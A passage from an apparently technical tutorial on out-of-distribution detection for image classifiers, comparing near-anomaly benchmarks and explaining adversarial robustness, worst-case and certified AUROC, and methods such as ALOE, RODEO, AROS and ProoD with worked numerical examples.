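| Swin-T, Vendi Novelty Score | 70.0% | 41.9% | – | – |
| Largest DINOv2, best of four output scores | – | – | 44.8% | – |
| EVA02-L, best of 21 scores | 33.1% | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |

A new score helps an ordinary network such as Swin-T, but the network still accepts 70% of the anomalies in SSB-hard as normal. EVA02-L's much better results are weak evidence about anomalies that are new to the network, because it had probably trained on labelled pictures of many of these objects. It trained on ImageNet-21K before the usual 1,000 classes, and both SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD take their anomalies from ImageNet-21K. Choosing the best of 21 scores separately for each test set also requires knowing which images are anomalies.

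None of the detectors in the table trained on outliers, so we can't tell from it whether outlier training works on near anomalies. The closest recent evidence comes from detectors that compare images with lists of other class names. For Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a GPT model to name 20 close relatives of each normal class, which gave about 19,600 names. With the best of eight image-and-text networks, the FPR95 was 51.3%. Adding names from WordNet barely changed it (51.2%), but it fell to 6.0% with the anomalies' true names.

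EOE, which also gets its names from a language model, helped only when it prompted the model for fine distinctions. With its two broader prompts, it did no better than a detector that uses only the names of the normal classes. Broad variety was enough for detecting unusual objects on a road, but here the comparison classes also had to include close relatives of the normal ones.

Fi-ImageNet-1k may exaggerate how badly detectors do on near anomalies in general. It consists of images that people had already mistaken for a normal class, so they are harder than a random sample of new classes would be. The ImageNet training set probably contains similar mistakes, because the same process produced its labels. If some of its "electric rays" are other fish, a classifier trained on them learns to label those fish as rays, and a detector that accepts the fish as normal is correctly reproducing its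 training data. With 655 images, sampling error is less than 4 points either way, so chance doesn't explain the difference between 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 16.9% on NINCO.

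## Does the detector hold when inputs are altered to deceive it?

The inputs in the tests so far had not been altered to deceive the detector. But a detector that flags a photograph may accept it after changes too small for a person to notice. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) give the example of an altered picture of a mailbox. If the detector accepts it, the task classifier behind it may report a stop sign. The detector can also wrongly reject a slightly altered stop sign, so that the system never responds to it.

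Training a discriminator doesn't prevent altered inputs from deceiving the detector, because a discriminator is also a neural network that adds up thousands of input values. Suppose its raw output is a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph, with weights that average 0.1 in size. Changing every value by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, can then move the output by up to 3.07, enough to raise the probability of being normal from 18% to 83%.

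### The worst case within a limit

Researchers usually set a limit ε and allow every altered image in which no colour value has moved by more than ε. One brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, and many studies use a limit of 8/255, or about 3% of the range. If s is the score, X a random normal input and Z a random anomaly, the *worst-case AUROC* is

P( s(X) > max s(Z′) ),

where the maximum runs over all allowed versions Z′ of the anomaly. In the earlier example with ten invented scores, the AUROC was 84%. If small changes could raise every anomaly's score by 0.05, the worst-case AUROC would be 76%. Some studies also alter the normal inputs to lower their scores. If those could fall by 0.03, the figure would be 72%. A completely deceived detector gets 0%, not 50%.

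Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network. A program can search for harmful changes, but it may miss the worst one, so the resulting *attacked AUROC* can be too high. A mathematical bound on the score gives a *guaranteed AUROC*, which can be too low. The worst-case AUROC lies between these two values.

An AUROC measured under attack can be far too optimistic if the attack is weak. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retested published detectors that had reported nearly perfect results under changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.03). They used a stronger attack and a smaller limit of 0.01. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, the AUROC under attack was 14.4% for the detector ATOM and 80.5% for ACET. With the two datasets swapped, ACET's fell to 0.2%.

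### Altering the outliers during training

The most common defence is to train on altered images. Chen and colleagues applied it to Outlier Exposure in a method called ALOE. Each training step searches for allowed changes to the images that increase the network's loss, then trains the network to classify the altered normal images correctly and to give every class the same probability on the altered outliers. The table shows what each part contributes, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, a limit of 1/255 on the changes, and both normal images and anomalies altered in the test.

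| Training | Ordinary AUROC | Attacked AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 91.6% | 10.3% |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% |
| Altered normal images, no outliers | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| Altered normal images, unaltered outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% |
| Altered normal images and altered outliers (ALOE) | 98.3% | 91.3% |

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) attributes the result in the third row to training without outliers, since a network trained only on altered normal images learns nothing about altered anomalies. ALOE did much better, but its FPR95 still rose from 5.5% to 54.0% under attack. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, its AUROC under attack was only 61.2%.

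*RODEO* limits alterations to 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for larger ones. In its tests on CIFAR-10, AUROC under attack was 5.0% for ALOE and 69.5% for RODEO. RODEO makes its outliers from the normal images. For a screw, it looks up related words such as "nail" and adds descriptions of faults such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to a photograph of a screw, and a diffusion model removes the noise while CLIP guides the picture towards one of these descriptions. RODEO discards pictures that still match "screw" too well, then trains a classifier, which has an extra class for outliers, on altered versions of both the normal images and the outliers.

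To see how much the source of the outliers matters, the researchers kept the training method and changed only the outliers. Each cell gives the AUROC on ordinary inputs and then on attacked ones, in one-vs-rest tests or their equivalent for medical scans and product defects.

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Head scans | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4% / 15.2% | 60.1% / 11.6% | 59.0% / 0.5% | 54.8% / 7.1% |
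| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% / 69.3% | 90.0% / 42.8% | 61.8% / 1.3% | 76.6% / 36.5% |
| Dream-OOD | 58.2% / 24.7% | 80.5% / 51.4% | 69.9% / 1.2% | 62.4% / 22.7% |
| RODEO | 87.4% / 70.2% | 99.4% / 94.6% | 87.3% / 68.6% | 85.1% / 65.6% |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary photographs worked almost as well as RODEO's outliers. RODEO's outliers gave large gains on digits and head scans, which look nothing like ImageNet images. On product defects, even RODEO's AUROC under attack was only 14.9%.

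*RODEO* also includes a theorem that favours near outliers, but it concerns errors at a fixed threshold. Suppose normal inputs follow a standard Gaussian, anomalies are centred on 4, and an attacker can move any input by 0.5. If the training outliers are also centred on 4, the boundary is at 2 and the error rate is 6.7%. If they are centred on 6, the boundary moves to 3 and the error rate rises to 15.7%. But both detectors rank inputs identically, so their AUROCs are equal and the theorem can't explain the differences in the table.

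This kind of training makes detectors worse on unaltered images. In tests on single CIFAR-10 classes, one detector built on CLIP had an AUROC of 99.6% on unaltered images, compared with 87.4% for RODEO, but its AUROC under attack was only 0.3%. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey, also warns that adding outliers to this training may make a network generalise less well on normal data.

### Stable features

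*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) introduces AROS, which trains a classifier on altered normal images. Instead of using altered outliers, it samples outliers in the classifier's feature space, much like VOS. Another part of the network then moves each feature vector according to a differential equation, dz/dt = h(z). Training shapes h so that normal inputs and outliers settle at different stable points.

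The equation dz/dt = z − z³ shows the idea with a single feature, z. It has stable points at 1 and −1, so a normal input whose feature starts at 0.7 or 1.3 ends up at 1, and a small change to the feature disappears. But if an attacker moves an anomaly's feature from −0.1 to 0.1, it also ends up at 1. Stability therefore helps only if the change leaves the feature on the correct side of 0, and the theorem behind AROS doesn't limit how far a small change to the pixels can move the features.

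Mirzaei and Mathis report that AROS raised AUROC under attack from 37.8% to 80.1% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies, and from 29.0% to 67.0% with the two swapped. No other detector in their comparison exceeded 50% on these pairs when alterations were limited to 8/255. These results come from searching for alterations that fool the detector, so a better search could still lower them, as happened with ATOM. *HALO* (2025), which also relies on training rather than a proof, aims to protect both classification and detection, and tests its method against attackers of different strengths.

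### Bounding one neuron

*Certified* detectors come with a proof that no allowed change to the input can raise the score above a stated value. The proof usually relies on *interval bound propagation*, which calculates the lowest and highest value each neuron can take, layer by layer.

Take a discriminator with a single neuron, a = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), which gives the probability of being normal as

p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), with g = 1 − 2a.

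For the input (0.9, 0.3), a is 1.5 and p is 0.12, so the detector flags it. If each value can change by up to 0.1, the neuron's output is lowest when x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.4, which gives a = 1.2 and p = 0.20. No change within that limit can raise p above 0.20. With a limit of 0.3, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.45, which is a weaker guarantee.

The bound is exact for one neuron but often loose for a deep network, because it ignores how neurons depend on one another. If two neurons output the same number x, and x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic only shows that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Such errors accumulate over many layers, so certified networks are usually shallow, and researchers train them to keep the bounds small.

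*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) applied these bounds to the task classifier's own confidence. Its method, GOOD ("Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection"), is unrelated to the 2025 method of the same name, which generates outliers with a diffusion model. With house numbers as the normal data and CIFAR-10 photographs as the anomalies, the 2020 method had an ordinary AUROC of 99.7% and a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% for alterations of up to 0.03.

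Detection was much harder with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, even at a limit of 0.01. When training penalised the bound on every outlier, the ordinary AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 70.0% and the guaranteed AUROC was 54.2%. Penalising it on only the easiest 80% of outliers raised the ordinary AUROC to 85.6% but lowered the guaranteed one to 42.3%. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which includes cats and trucks, as CIFAR-10 does. A network can't guarantee low confidence on those outliers without also losing confidence on normal images.

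### A certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

Meinke and colleagues avoid having to bound the task classifier. Their method, ProoD, trains a separate discriminator with five layers by minimising

−(average of log p̂(x) over the normal data) − (average of log(1 − p̄(z)) over the outliers).

Here p̂(x) is the estimated probability that x is normal, and p̄(z) is the highest probability that the interval bounds allow anywhere within the limit around the outlier z. ProoD then combines the discriminator with an ordinary classifier through the mixture score. If the classifier gives class k the probability q_k, the final probability is p̂·q_k + (1 − p̂)/K. Since q_k can't exceed 1, no change within the limit can raise the final confidence above

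p̄ + (1 − p̄)/K,

whatever the classifier does. With ten classes and p̄ = 0.20, as in the one-neuron example, this is 0.28. The classifier can therefore be as deep as the engineer likes. On unaltered anomalies it provides most of the detection, and the discriminator limits the damage when an attacker deceives it.

The discriminator's training gives altered outliers the same weight as normal images, which tends to make p̂ low for normal images too. To correct this, Meinke and colleagues add a constant to g, which amounts to assuming that anomalies are rarer. They add 3 for CIFAR-10, which multiplies the odds of being normal by about 20. The constant improves ordinary detection but weakens the guarantee. In the one-neuron example, adding 3 would raise p̄ from 0.20 to 0.83 and the bound on the confidence from 0.28 to 0.85.

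They then train the classifier with the confidence loss while the discriminator stays fixed. The table shows the results with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, OpenImages as the outliers and a limit of 0.01 on changes to the anomalies.

| Detector | Accuracy | CIFAR-100, ordinary AUROC | CIFAR-100, guaranteed | House numbers, ordinary AUROC | House numbers, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 94.9% | 91.1% | 0% | 97.3% | 0% |
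| GOOD (2020), easiest 80% of outliers | 87.4% | 76.7% | 47.1% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Certified discriminator alone | – | 62.9% | 57.1% | 72.6% | 65.6% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.1% | 98.3% | 53.3% |

ProoD matches Outlier Exposure in classification accuracy and nearly matches it in detecting unaltered anomalies, and it also guarantees a minimum AUROC when inputs are altered. On each of the main test sets, a search for deceptive alterations lowered the AUROC to within 1.4 points of that minimum, so a better proof could raise the guarantee by no more than that. With nine kinds of ImageNet animal as the normal data and flowers as the anomalies, the AUROC was 96.9% on unaltered inputs, but the guaranteed minimum was 57.5%. When the discriminator was added to a trained classifier without retraining it, the guaranteed minimum was still 50.1%.

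However, a guaranteed AUROC near 50% is weak protection. If ties count as half, a detector that gives every input the same score gets 50% no matter how the inputs are altered. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC was only 17.3% to 22.5% on real images.

The weakness is clearer in FPR95, the share of anomalies accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. ProoD accepted 9.1% of unaltered house-number images at this threshold, but a search found changes that made it accept all of them. For CIFAR-100 images, the share rose from 48.0% to 99.7%. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can give a useful guarantee for FPR95. ProoD guarantees that many altered anomalies score below the most confidently recognised normal images, but the FPR95 threshold must also accept normal images that are recognised with less confidence.

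### Far from the data

ProoD also has a guarantee for inputs far from all the training data. Many networks are built from neurons like the one above, which output zero or a weighted sum. Far enough out in any direction, such a network is linear, so the differences between its class outputs usually keep growing and its confidence approaches 100%. If two outputs differ by 1 at some point and by 10 at a point ten times as far out, the confidence rises from 73% to 99.995%.

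Meinke and colleagues prevent this by requiring all the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. The neurons feeding into that layer can't output less than zero, so g falls as their outputs grow. In the one-neuron example, multiplying the input by 10 gives a = 15 and g = −29. The probability of being normal is then practically zero, and with ten classes the confidence falls to 10%. The proof requires the output of at least one of these neurons to keep growing as the input moves in the chosen direction, which was true in every case they checked. This protection matters less for photographs, whose colour values have a fixed range, than for measurements without an upper limit.

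### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof covers changes only up to the chosen limit. When Meinke and colleagues tested the same ProoD detectors at 8/255, about three times the limit used in training, the detectors still had a guaranteed AUROC, but it fell from 46.1% to 39.2% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and from 57.5% to 42.8% for animals against flowers.

The guarantee that interval bounds give here also covers only small changes to each pixel. It doesn't cover shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which can change the values along a sharp edge by far more than 0.01 although the picture looks the same. Nor does it cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels by a lot. *Randomised smoothing*, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of an input, can give guarantees when the limit applies to the overall size of the change instead of to each pixel. Meinke and colleagues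 note that detectors certified this way were well behind the best ones even on unaltered inputs. Work on smoothing continues, for example in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026).

ProoD's guarantee doesn't apply to altered normal images, so an attacker could still make the detector reject a real stop sign. We also shouldn't expect a detector to notice the tampering itself. Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 photographs to mislead the task classifier, and various detectors that would flag 5% of unaltered photographs flagged only 4% to 13% of the altered ones. They consider this correct because an altered picture of a dog still shows a dog, even if the classifier calls it a cat.

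A bound can't correct a detector that already accepts an anomaly. In the earlier example, the detector gave the unaltered fox a 0.6 probability of being normal, so no valid upper bound for it can be below 0.6. Even a detector that separates unaltered near anomalies well may still lack a useful guarantee. The 2020 method GOOD, trained on handwritten digits, separated them from letters with an AUROC of 99.0% on unaltered inputs, but at a limit of 0.3 it could guarantee an AUROC of only 3.3%.
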